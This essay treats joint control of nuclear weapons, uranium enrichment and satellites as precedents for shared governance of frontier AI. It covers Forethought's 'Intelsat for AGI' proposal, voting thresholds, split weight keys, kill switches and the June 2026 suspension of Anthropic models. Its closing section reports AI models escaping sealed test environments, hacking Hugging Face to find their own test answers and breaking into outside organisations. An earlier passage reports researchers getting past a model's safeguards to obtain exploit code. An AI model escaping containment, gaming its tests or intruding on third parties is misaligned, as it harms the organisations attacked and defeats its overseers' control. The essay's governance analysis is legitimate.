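# Joint control of nuclear weapons, uranium enrichment and satellites as precedents for shared control of AI

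## What joint control means

Joint control is an arrangement in which no party can make a given decision about a technology alone. Several recent proposals, some built around the United States and some around mid-sized countries, would apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time. A group of governments would own or supervise those models together, and no government could release a model or change its training alone. Before governments sign such an agreement, it is reasonable to ask whether states have ever done anything similar and whether it worked.

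From the 1950s on, the United States and its allies shared nuclear missiles and bombs and a network of communications satellites, and three European countries shared the means of enriching uranium. The weaker partners had real control in some of these cases and little in others. None of these cases is a close match for AI. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Hatz notes that critics often reject such lessons because nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI has uses across the economy. Hatz thinks the critics dismiss these lessons too early. A precedent also supplies vocabulary and warnings, and it helps to know when a policy succeeded with uranium for reasons that do not hold for software.

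### Keys, custody and votes

Two business partners, Anna and Ben, each hold the key to one of the two locks on a bank box, so the box opens only when both take part. Each partner has negative control, the ability to stop something from happening (a veto), because either can keep the box shut by staying at home. Positive control is the ability to make something happen, such as the launch of a missile or the deployment of an AI model, and Anna and Ben have it only together. The military version of their box is the dual key, a physical arrangement in which two parties must each act before anyone can use a weapon.

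Governments differ in the kind of control they want. A veto is enough for a government that fears a launch it never agreed to. But if it fears that its partner will fail to act during an invasion, it wants positive control, meaning the power to launch on its own, which a dual key does not allow.

The bank has custody, which means it possesses and guards the box but has no right to decide when the box opens. Possession still gives the bank the time and access to break in. States have also argued over where custody ends. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) reproduces a warning that the US Secretary of State, Christian Herter, received before the United States and Britain decided in 1960 to keep American warheads fitted to missiles that British crews operated. The warning was that if American custody came down to holding one of two firing keys, the ally with the other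 key could claim exclusive custody on the same ground.

Bodies with more than two members usually vote, and where the members differ greatly in size they often weight votes by each member's use, investment or share of ownership. Whether this amounts to joint control depends on how many votes each kind of decision requires, so a country's share of the votes means little on its own. Suppose three members hold 60, 25 and 15 of 100 votes. If a simple majority carries a motion, the largest member decides everything alone and there is no joint control. With a two-thirds threshold, the largest member needs one ally, but either will do, so neither of the smaller members has a veto. At a threshold of 80 votes, the member with 25 gains a veto and the member with 15 still has none. The largest member can block a motion at all of these thresholds.

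### The four arrangements

Thor was an American nuclear missile with a range of 1,500 miles. Under an agreement of February 1958, the United States stationed 60 Thors in Britain. Royal Air Force crews ran the missiles, American officers kept charge of the warheads, and a dual key let either government physically block a launch. The last missiles came off operational duty in August 1963, according to Twigge and Scott.

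Nuclear sharing is the practice in NATO, the North American and European military alliance, by which allied forces train to deliver US nuclear weapons that stay in US custody until the US government releases them. The name misleads many people. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023* that one country does not simply hand its weapons or its launch authority to another, and NATO (2026) still describes US control and custody as "absolute". The first American weapons of this kind reached Europe in 1954, and the alliance adopted its first formal arrangement in 1957. The practice may grow. In June, The Aviationist (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, listed six European host countries, one more than Kristensen and colleagues had counted, and described talks about adding others.

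Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, through the Treaty of Almelo, which they signed in March 1970. The treaty, published by the UK government as *Agreement on Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge* (1971), gives each country one vote on a supervising committee, which must decide unanimously. Urenco still operates. According to its *Governance*, the British and Dutch governments each own a third and two German utilities own the rest, while the governments' committee oversees safeguards, secrecy and exports but not daily operations.

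Intelsat built and ran a global network of communications satellites. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964 under interim agreements that weighted votes by use of the system. Definitive agreements replaced these in 1973, and Intelsat was privatised in 2001. This outline comes from *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle the arrival of very advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.

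### Why reactor fuel and bomb material come from the same machines

Missiles and satellites need little explanation. Enriched uranium needs some, because the difficulty of sharing it lies in the physics.

Natural uranium is more than 99 percent uranium-238 and only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form, or isotope, that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Nearly all commercial reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, according to the US Department of Energy's *Uranium Enrichment, Explained* (2025). Bomb designers prefer more than 90 percent, and physicist John Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* gives 93 percent as the figure that specialists often call ideal.

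The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate them by weight, which differs by about one percent. Plants usually do this with gas centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin uranium in gas form at 50,000 revolutions a minute or more. The heavier molecules move towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the axis very slightly richer in uranium-235. That richer gas passes to the next centrifuge, and the poorer gas goes back to the previous one. A single centrifuge separates very little, so plants connect hundreds or thousands of them.

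Centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if the operator sends the gas through more stages. Holdren compares the two uses in separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A modern commercial centrifuge delivers about 50 units a year, and a large power reactor needs about 146,000 a year, so some 2,900 centrifuges can keep one reactor in fuel. Material for a bomb of the simplest design takes about 10,000 units, and a more efficient design takes about half that. The same centrifuges could therefore instead produce enough material for roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year.

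Making ordinary reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to make uranium for a bomb. Enriching uranium to 5 percent uranium-235 takes 71 percent of the work of enriching it to 93 percent. A rough count, assuming no uranium-235 is wasted, shows why. Of 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. To make those 7 atoms 5 percent of the total, the plant must remove 860 of the others. To reach 93 percent, it must remove only about 130 more. A commercial treaty about power-station fuel therefore had to cover weapons too. At Almelo, the three governments promised that the joint enterprises would not make weapons-grade uranium for bombs.

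### What there is to control in AI

A trained AI model consists of model weights, a very large set of numbers. Running the model requires both the weights and enough compute, meaning the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Whoever has both can run it. Someone who has compute but not the weights can still train a new model, given money, time and people who know how.

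Model weights are roughly comparable to enriched uranium, and compute to centrifuges, but uranium has no counterpart to an AI system's alignment target, which is what developers train the system to value and whom they train it to serve. Developers often write this target down in a document called a model specification. A Thor missile had coordinates, but no values for anyone to agree on. Somebody has to choose an AI system's alignment target, and a party with the weights and some compute can later train the model towards a different one. Control over who may run a model is separate from control over its alignment target, and a treaty could easily secure one and neglect the other.

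### Deciding later, and together

Joint control appeals particularly to people who think humanity should not settle its hardest questions of value yet. They think people today are probably wrong about a good deal, and that very powerful AI could make those errors permanent. Forethought has described one form this delay could take, the "long reflection", a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which people debate what a good life is and what the most flourishing society would look like. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* also recommends delaying events that could force civilisation onto one path, for example by preventing autocracy after AGI and making any new global governance explicitly temporary.

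A promise to decide together later means little, though, if one party can decide alone in the meantime. Suppose a dozen governments agree to settle in ten years whom the most powerful AI systems should serve, and until then one of them holds the weights and the data centres. Without denouncing the agreement, that government could train the systems towards its own alignment target and use them to build up its wealth and armed forces. The others could still vote at the end of the ten years, but the question would already be settled. To keep the decision open, they need negative control over training and use during that time, meaning the power to stop the holder.

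Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project designed to avoid locking in major decisions and to prevent any single country from ending up in control of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The largest member could not make certain decisions alone, including the choice of alignment targets. The draft treaty is interim, with definitive arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner.

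However, postponing a decision tends to favor whatever is already in place. A model in daily use needs an alignment target, so the parties must agree on a provisional one at the start, and every later veto over changes protects it. Vetoes can also protect the interim arrangement itself. A member that benefits from that arrangement has a strong reason to refuse each proposed successor, and a treaty deadline will not by itself make that member agree. Joint control that keeps a question open can also prevent the parties from ever settling it, so the rule for what happens when they fail to agree may matter as much as the veto.

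### Four tests

The bank box is enough to show what one should ask of any such arrangement, whether for missiles or for models.

One test of joint control is whether each party can block a decision. If Anna can open Ben's lock with a hairpin, he has a veto only as long as she chooses to respect it. The evidence therefore includes the engineering and people's habits as well as the written agreement: where people stand, what each of them holds, and who would notice a breach. The answer can also differ from one decision to the next, since a partner may be able to stop a launch but have no say in where the missile points.

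A separate question is whether any party can take the shared asset and use it alone. That depends more on who has physical custody than on who has the legal right, and often also on how long it would take. If the asset is locked in a box that takes a week to drill open, the absent partner has a week to find out and respond, but an hour would be too short to help.

Joint control depends on whether a party can rebuild the controlled item outside the arrangement. Two good locks can secure a box of gold, but if the box holds a recipe that Anna wrote, she can write it out again at home without Ben's key. The ability to rebuild also affects negotiations before anyone signs. Forethought recounts that European governments considered threatening to launch a rival to Intelsat, realised that their technology wasn't good enough, and negotiated for the best terms they could get.

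Finally, partners' interests can change. They may quarrel, a new technology may make the thing they jointly control worthless, or one partner may stop needing the others. An arrangement can provide for this by letting partners leave while keeping some of their duties in force. Under the Treaty of Almelo, any of the three governments could leave after ten years on one year's notice, but its undertakings on weapons, safeguards and secrecy would stay in force until the parties had agreed on something to replace them.

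## The case for a joint AI project led by the United States

The United States could manage without partners in AI more easily than any of its allies could, so it needs a reason to accept joint control. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes to win its agreement by giving allies real influence over only a small number of decisions, while the United States runs everything else from day to day. Forethought expects a US-led project of this kind to deliver most of the benefits of an international one while being easier to agree on and less prone to bureaucracy.

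If America's allies stay out of a joint project, an American company or the American government may well build AGI anyway, and the allies will have little say in it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a possible intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that the leading project pulls far ahead of everyone else. That project could grow into a world government without anyone having chosen it for that role. Forethought therefore wants a coalition of democracies to run the first AGI project, under rules that are openly temporary.

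A coalition might also be safer than a single democracy. Few democratic leaders want to be dictators, but a country that controls AGI alone is at risk if its leader is one of them. Forethought argues that in a group, the outcome depends more on what the typical leader wants than on the exceptional one, and each government demands checks because it fears the others. A joint project far ahead of its competitors could also stop for a few months at a dangerous point without losing its lead.

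### Why Intelsat is the model

People who want governments to build AGI often cite the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, or CERN, the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of particle accelerators. In its March 2025 report, Forethought objects that the Manhattan Project was military and CERN is scientific, while people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce. It suggests also considering Intelsat, which was set up to run communications satellites, a commercial technology that also mattered strategically. Intelsat's founders reached agreement in two years, which would matter if AGI is close. Forethought doesn't rank Intelsat above the other two models, and it leaves open whether anyone should centralise AGI development at all.

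Forethought concedes that AGI differs from satellites in several ways. AGI could be worth far more, which may help, since even a small share would be valuable enough for allies to accept terms that favour the United States. The United States also depends on its allies more than it did in the 1960s, because Dutch and Taiwanese companies fill roles in the chip supply chain that nobody else can currently fill. This gives allies more bargaining power but could slow the talks, since the Intelsat negotiations went quickly partly because Europe was weak. Governments have so far been less involved in developing AI than they were in developing satellites, so they would have to hire experts quickly.

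The remaining difference, AGI's greater military importance, is the hardest to overcome. The United States may not want to share such a technology, and even if it did, its export laws could be an obstacle. Forethought thinks a small membership would make the problem manageable. But in the satellite era, armed forces built separate classified systems, which left governments free to share the civilian one. That separation would be much harder with AI, because a model that is good at ordinary programming is likely to be useful for cyberattacks too.

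### Why a leading state might share

Before Intelsat, the United States had the technology and money to build a satellite system alone, and its allies put no serious pressure on it to share control. It shared control anyway, mainly to win Cold War prestige, but also because it needed other countries' consent to put ground stations on their soil. Forethought takes this as evidence that a dominant state can have selfish reasons to give up some control.

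Partners in a joint AGI project could offer the United States money, researchers and chips. Forethought suggests that foreign researchers may grow reluctant to work on a project that would leave their own countries powerless, and that some of the best American researchers might not want to work on a purely national government project. Partners could give the United States priority for advanced chips, or even agree to sell the best ones only to the joint project. Outside checks would also reduce the danger that one American leader or agency takes control of the technology, though this may not appeal to a leader who wants that control.

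Allies could make threats too. The Dutch could withhold the lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto chips, and other governments could close their markets to American AI or start a rival project. Forethought admits that many of these moves are "far outside the current realm of likelihood". It argues that if American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet did, the main appeal of a joint project is sharing the cost. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they may offer much more for allied help, and frightened allies may carry out threats that now look absurd. Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely if leaders expect an intelligence explosion, but that they are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet.

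The second situation is less favourable to sharing than this suggests. A government that expects AGI to bring decisive power has more use for its allies' chips but also more to lose by giving them a veto. Forethought replies that the threats may not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little. Such a small concession makes American consent easier to imagine, but it also limits what the allies would gain.

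The United States' actions so far support only half of the argument. In 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models, which about two dozen countries have joined. AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a draft American letter warning partners that they cannot also belong to China's rival organisation. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to use AI for scientific discovery and give researchers more computing power. The United States clearly values partners and their supply chains. But neither initiative, as reported, gives partners a vote on how American models are trained or deployed, so the United States may be able to get much of what it wants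 without sharing control.

### The proposed design

Forethought's note of January 2026 contains a detailed proposal, called "Intelsat for AGI", and a draft treaty. The project would have nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing countries: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, would be included because of their place in the chip supply chain. Taiwan makes the most important chips but would not be a founder, because Forethought hopes that leaving it out will make China more willing to join as an ordinary member.

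The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't attack members or train frontier models without permission. The project would fund successive training runs by selling the last 23 percent in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries would get votes.

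The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and might pay for training runs three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations without the project's approval. Non-members in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to its models, a share of profits and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would refuse all AI-related trade with everyone else.

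The draft treaty reserves nine "major decisions" for a special majority:

- which company develops the AGI
- what limits to place on the model specification, for example to stop the AI from being loyal to one country or person
- when to deploy a model
- when to release a model's weights
- whether to pass intellectual property to private companies
- whether to refuse a willing applicant for membership
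- whether a non-member is in good standing
- whether to amend the treaty
- how to enforce the project's agreements

The list covers the alignment target, which is more than the allies could expect from an American company. It does not cover when to start a training run or how large to make it. A special majority would have to approve a general safety policy for development, but within that policy the United States could set the pace alone. Enforcement is also on the list, so if the United States broke the agreement, the others could not vote to enforce it without American support.

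### What the votes add up to

Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would always have. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. Whether the two-thirds rule restrains the United States depends on how many of the other shares carry votes, which the proposal does not make entirely clear. Shares that companies buy carry no votes. The 10 percent reserved for countries in good standing might carry some, since votes follow equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership only.

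| Shares that carry votes | Total votes | US share | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 78% | None |
| Founders' and reserved shares, with companies buying all 23 on sale | 77 | 68% | None |
| Founders' shares and the 23 on sale, with countries buying all of them | 90 | 58% | 8 |
| All shares | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

The United States could carry any major decision by itself as long as the total was no more than 78 votes, because its 52 votes are exactly two thirds of 78. Above that total it would need help, and if all 100 shares voted, it would need nearly every vote of the other eight founders or some support from outside. The total would probably be lowest at the beginning, before other countries had bought shares, when the project would choose its developer and write its first alignment target. In every row, the United States holds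 more than a third of the votes, so it could block any major decision.

According to both Forethought's summary and its main table, a major decision needs the agreement of two thirds of the founding members as well as two thirds of the votes. This second condition changes the result. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so the United States would need the support of five of its eight partners. Any four founders could block a major decision, but no ally could block one alone.

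The draft treaty omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. The footnotes, which also appear in a forum copy of the note called *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, do not mention the difference. Forethought very probably intended to require founders' consent, because it includes the condition twice, introduces the treaty as a more detailed version of the same proposal, and describes the rule for major decisions as a meaningful constraint on American power. Without founders' consent, there might be no such constraint in the project's first years. But governments would sign the treaty, not the summary, so the allies' lawyers would need to restore the condition.

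### Keys and off-switches

The allies would have a safeguard besides their votes. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt the model weights and split the key among the nine founders using a threshold scheme, a cryptographic method that would let any six of them, but no fewer, recover it. Each government would hold one part regardless of its equity, so the United States would need five partners to unlock the weights even if it could win the vote alone.

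It also means that six allies could unlock the weights without the United States. They would have no right to deploy the model, since the United States could block that vote, but they might have somewhere to run it, because half of the project's computing power would be outside American territory. American negotiators would surely notice this and could ask for a scheme in which the American part is always necessary. The United States could then physically prevent the others from unlocking the weights, but would still need five of them to unlock the weights itself. All of this assumes that split weights can stay split while the model is in use, which is a separate technical question.

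Forethought also wants kill switches in the data centres, with access for the leaders of every founding member, in case the United States tries to seize the data centres after creating AGI. If each leader could use the switches alone, New Zealand could shut down the whole project, which is far more power than its vote would give it. *My favourite version of an international AGI project* concedes in a footnote that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this". A milder alternative is for each founder to own a fraction of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. If those fractions followed the founders' equity, the eight allies together could destroy about 22 percent of the chips in protest, which would be expensive but would leave the United States with enough to continue the project.

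### A partnership without votes

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading AI companies. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which the American company Lockheed Martin builds the aircraft with subcontractors in several allied countries. Allies fall into three tiers according to how much they pay, and their tier affects how much technology they receive and how early. Belfield rejects CERN as a model because CERN's research has little military use, which made it possible to include rivals.

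Allies in this partnership would probably have no formal say. Belfield considers consensus and several kinds of voting, and expects the United States to reject them all because they risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted. The US government would consult its partners and then decide. Their influence would come from the terms they negotiated before joining and from their freedom to leave, taking their money, engineers and chip supplies with them. The training clusters would be in the United States, under American guard. Allies would either use the finished model remotely or, if security allowed, receive its weights, which licensed companies or agencies would run under monitoring.

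One party can take every decision alone, so this is not joint control in the sense used here. Allies' threat to leave could still matter early on, when the project needs them most, but it would weaken once the chips were installed in American data centres and the model was trained. An ally that left then, even with a copy of the model, could not stop the United States from using its own copy or training a successor. Forethought's split weights and off-switches address this loss of leverage.

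Belfield thinks consultation alone would do some good. An American president would find it harder to prepare a surprise attack using advanced AI if allies and companies had to know about the work, so rivals such as China might feel less threatened. The project would also produce risk assessments and records of training runs for its members, and could show parts of them to outsiders. Belfield compares the partnership with a purely national project and with private companies on seven properties. The partnership ranks first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, but the low ranking for feasibility is notable because the plan would require so little of the United States.

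### More members, more leaks

Every additional member adds people and buildings through which a spy could reach the model weights. Forethought lists this among the disadvantages of an international project compared with an American one. Belfield says the debate is haunted by the example of Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who passed secrets from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union.

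Belfield replies that several Americans spied for the Soviet Union too, and that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies. A joint project might also be more secure than the companies it replaced. When Belfield wrote, no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. That level is meant to stop only criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

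Forethought's 2025 report answers the objection by suggesting that the project could limit membership to the Five Eyes or give only a few founders full technical access. The first answer is weaker for the later design, because four of its nine founders are outside the Five Eyes. Splitting the weights helps more, because a thief would have to collect six parts to recover the stored model, so extra holders need not make that copy easier to steal. But the design puts half of the computing power outside the United States, and each site where the model runs needs its own staff and guards.

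Keeping the model weights secure conflicts with sharing control of them. If Belfield's partnership kept the weights in American data centres, thieves would have fewer places to break into, but the allies would have no copy if the United States broke its word. Sending the weights to licensed bodies in allied countries would give the allies a working model, though no veto, and would give thieves more targets.

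### Rival plans

The plan also has critics who would spread control in other ways. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) argues that new international organisations tend to be slow and untested, and that one with staff from many countries would struggle to keep secrets. Bostrom would rather let people and governments around the world buy voting shares in the companies that develop AGI, because property law and corporate governance already exist and powerful investors would defend them. This could start at once, but it would bind the United States less, since the host government could still block a product or halt development against shareholders' wishes. Bostrom wants the host government to promise not to nationalise the company, and that promise would face the same pressure as a treaty if AGI proved decisive for national security.

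Several works from 2026 question whether there should be one dominant project. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, publishing all AI research and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Forethought wants a monopoly so that the leader can slow down safely, whereas *AI 2040* relies on rivals that can destroy one another's computing power. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) also favours several partly independent centres of control, each of which has its own means of acting and watches the others.

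*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) sees advantages in a single global project, which could devote more effort to safety than competing companies do. But the project would need a perhaps unprecedented degree of coordination between states, and if it succeeded, it could become powerful compared with any one of them. In Forethought's design, the United States is the member best placed to direct that power, so its allies' protection would depend heavily on the founders' consent rule and on the locks.

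Forethought published its proposal as unfinished work that it did not plan to pursue. William MacAskill, who wrote the January 2026 note, still tentatively favoured an international project but had become more hesitant since the first draft. According to a footnote in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he had come to think it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment. Either would weaken the case for replacing competing companies with a government monopoly.

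## The case for mid-sized countries building AI together

A government with a small share in an American AI project would still depend on the United States to keep its word. Forethought's split keys and off-switches are meant to reduce that dependence, but the United States might not accept them. Some researchers conclude that mid-sized countries should pool their money, chips and people to build their own frontier models.

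*Access is Not Safety*, by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, objects that Europe gets its best cyber tools from a private company under licence from a foreign government, which can revoke access at will. The paper was written after the US government did roughly that in the summer of 2026.

### Eighteen days in June

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, so they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar. On 2 June it extended this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that these included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

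Anthropic offered ENISA access, but new partners first had to meet its security requirements. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* quotes an ENISA official confirming that the agency did not yet have active access. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that ENISA received Mythos 5 on 2 June, but Anthropic was then offering the earlier Preview, and Mythos 5 was not publicly known until a week later.

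On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that this included its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

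The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

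On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026). These were American organisations. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

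### What allies could do about it

Allies could do very little. The Commerce Department had issued an order to an American company under American law, and no ally had a vote on it. European leaders met President Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in France that month, but according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* they did not discuss the order. Before NATO's July summit in Ankara, an official told Politico that the closing statement would mention AI only briefly. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* also cites a former NATO official, who explained that allies avoid formally discussing subjects on which they disagree.

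Switching suppliers would have helped only partly. The EU had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. But in the same month, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited its newer GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. Europe's place in the chip supply chain might have given it some leverage. Instead, Axios reports, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, in the last days of the suspension.

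The EU also has some legal power over AI companies. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of its AI Act that cover the most capable general models, and it had said beforehand that it would use these powers to get access to Mythos if necessary. But it has no power over the US government. If the Commission demanded a model that the US government had forbidden a company to export, the company would have to break one of the two laws or leave the European market.

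The Commission confirmed in September, more than three months after the offer, that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. It would not say whether political pressure had secured the access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA did not get the newer version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit.

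So the United States has negative control over its allies' use of these models, much as it does over the American nuclear bombs stationed in Europe, and the allies have no matching veto. Three facts weaken the episode as evidence of American coercion: the stated worry was a security flaw, American customers lost the models too, and the government backed down within three weeks. But the episode does prove that the United States can cut off access without consulting anyone.

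### The Oxford-led blueprint

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues had warned of such a cut-off the previous November in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). Charles Martinet of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the drafting, and the 29 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning. The paper addresses "bridge powers", countries with real strengths in AI but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone. Such a country can adopt American or Chinese systems and become dependent on them, or hold back and grow weaker. The blueprint proposes that bridge powers form a partnership to avoid both outcomes.

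Mid-sized countries start far behind, according to the blueprint's figures. The United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. In October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China 231,000, and the other six G7 members 79,000 combined. The blueprint projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a leading computing cluster from $3 billion to about $21 billion. It warns that these projections are unreliable and cites other forecasters who expect much higher costs.

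Pooling makes sense because training a model costs the same however many people later use it. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Several countries could share the cost of training, and each could then run the model as much as it needed.

Members would contribute different mixes of money, computing power, data and researchers. The blueprint relies on public supercomputers such as Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000 chips, and on five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) reports that the EU opened its call for seven gigafactories only on 30 July 2026, so the 2027 date now looks very optimistic. Members would also share the cost of paying experts to label and check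 training data, which companies don't get free from the internet.

The blueprint says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. This is less impressive than it sounds, because it counts anyone born elsewhere, even someone who has spent a whole career in California. The partnership would have to persuade such people to move, and under the blueprint it would try to do this with good salaries, large computers and a mission they would be proud of.

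The blueprint's two main precedents are CERN and Airbus, the European aircraft maker. CERN offers a method for sharing costs and benefits. Members could contribute calibrated amounts of money, chips, data or talent, and receive access and licensing rights in proportion. The blueprint cites Airbus as evidence that European countries can together break into an industry that American companies dominate. According to the blueprint, both precedents would need considerable adapting, since AI moves much faster than particle physics or aircraft design.

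Neither precedent is much of a guide to joint control, though. A member of an AI partnership might well take home a copy of the weights and run the model alone, which no member of CERN can do with the accelerator. The blueprint gives no voting rule. It proposes oversight by member states, wide freedom for the managers and quick decisions, and it leaves the founders to choose whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* is a little more definite. Member countries, initially EU states and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada, would have ultimate control, while two boards of independent experts would advise on the project's mission and on scaling and deployment. Even under that plan, it matters a great deal whether one country can block a deployment or a majority can overrule it.

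### Training one model in several countries

Until recently, a partnership would have had to agree on a site for one enormous data centre. Developers needed their chips close together because the chips exchange information constantly during training. They also needed more electricity than any single European site can supply.

Distributed training may remove that requirement. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) defines it as training across several physically distant pools of compute, coordinated by one central body. In DiLoCo, a method described in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, each site trains its own complete copy of the model for up to 500 steps. The sites then combine what their copies have learned and resume training. This cuts the traffic between them about 500-fold, with only a small loss of performance.

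The loss grows as sites are added, and going from one site to eight has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. *Pooling Europe's compute*, a RAND report by Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), puts Europe's operating stock at the start of 2026 at about 123,000 H100 equivalents. If the owners handed over all of it, spread evenly across eight sites, it would be equivalent to roughly 82,000 at one site. This assumes that the same loss applies at that size, which nobody has shown. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that the newer techniques remain undemonstrated at the scale of the largest frontier models.

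The RAND report finds that distributed training would help most with electricity supply and politics. Electricity companies are more willing to supply several smaller sites than one giant one, and developers can wait in several countries' grid connection queues at once. That could matter a lot for Germany, which has the longest data centre project timelines of the countries ranked by the Carnegie Endowment (2026). More governments would also get a data centre in their own country, which should make them keener to join.

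Building AI together would not produce any chips. One report expects Europe to have about 3.2 million H100 equivalents by 2030, counting everything confirmed or likely, and the United States at least 19.4 million. Europe would rise from about an eleventh of the American total to at most a sixth, while the gap would grow from 1.3 million to more than 16 million. The Future Society, a think tank, warns that Europe's share of world capacity could fall even if the EU carries out its plan to at least triple its data centre capacity in five to seven years, because the rest of the world may grow faster.

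Distributed training also changes who has custody of the model. With a method like DiLoCo, every host country has a working copy on its territory. This protects members from being cut off by one another, a protection they lacked in June. But any host could also leave with its copy and train it towards a different alignment target. Unless the partners find a way to lock the copies, pooling compute this way gives each host positive control but no reliable veto over the others.

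### Access is not safety

Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also make an argument that would hold even if the United States promised never to cut anyone off. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to their own test. Anthropic then searched its records and found cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations from environments that should have been sealed. One of the incidents involved Mythos 5, the model Europe had been anxious to get.

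A customer can decline to use an AI model but has no say in how its developer trains it, how carefully the developer tests it or how soon the developer releases the next one. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want mid-sized countries to influence those decisions. They think a partnership of democracies could put more weight on trustworthiness than companies racing one another do, though they concede it would not favour safety by default.

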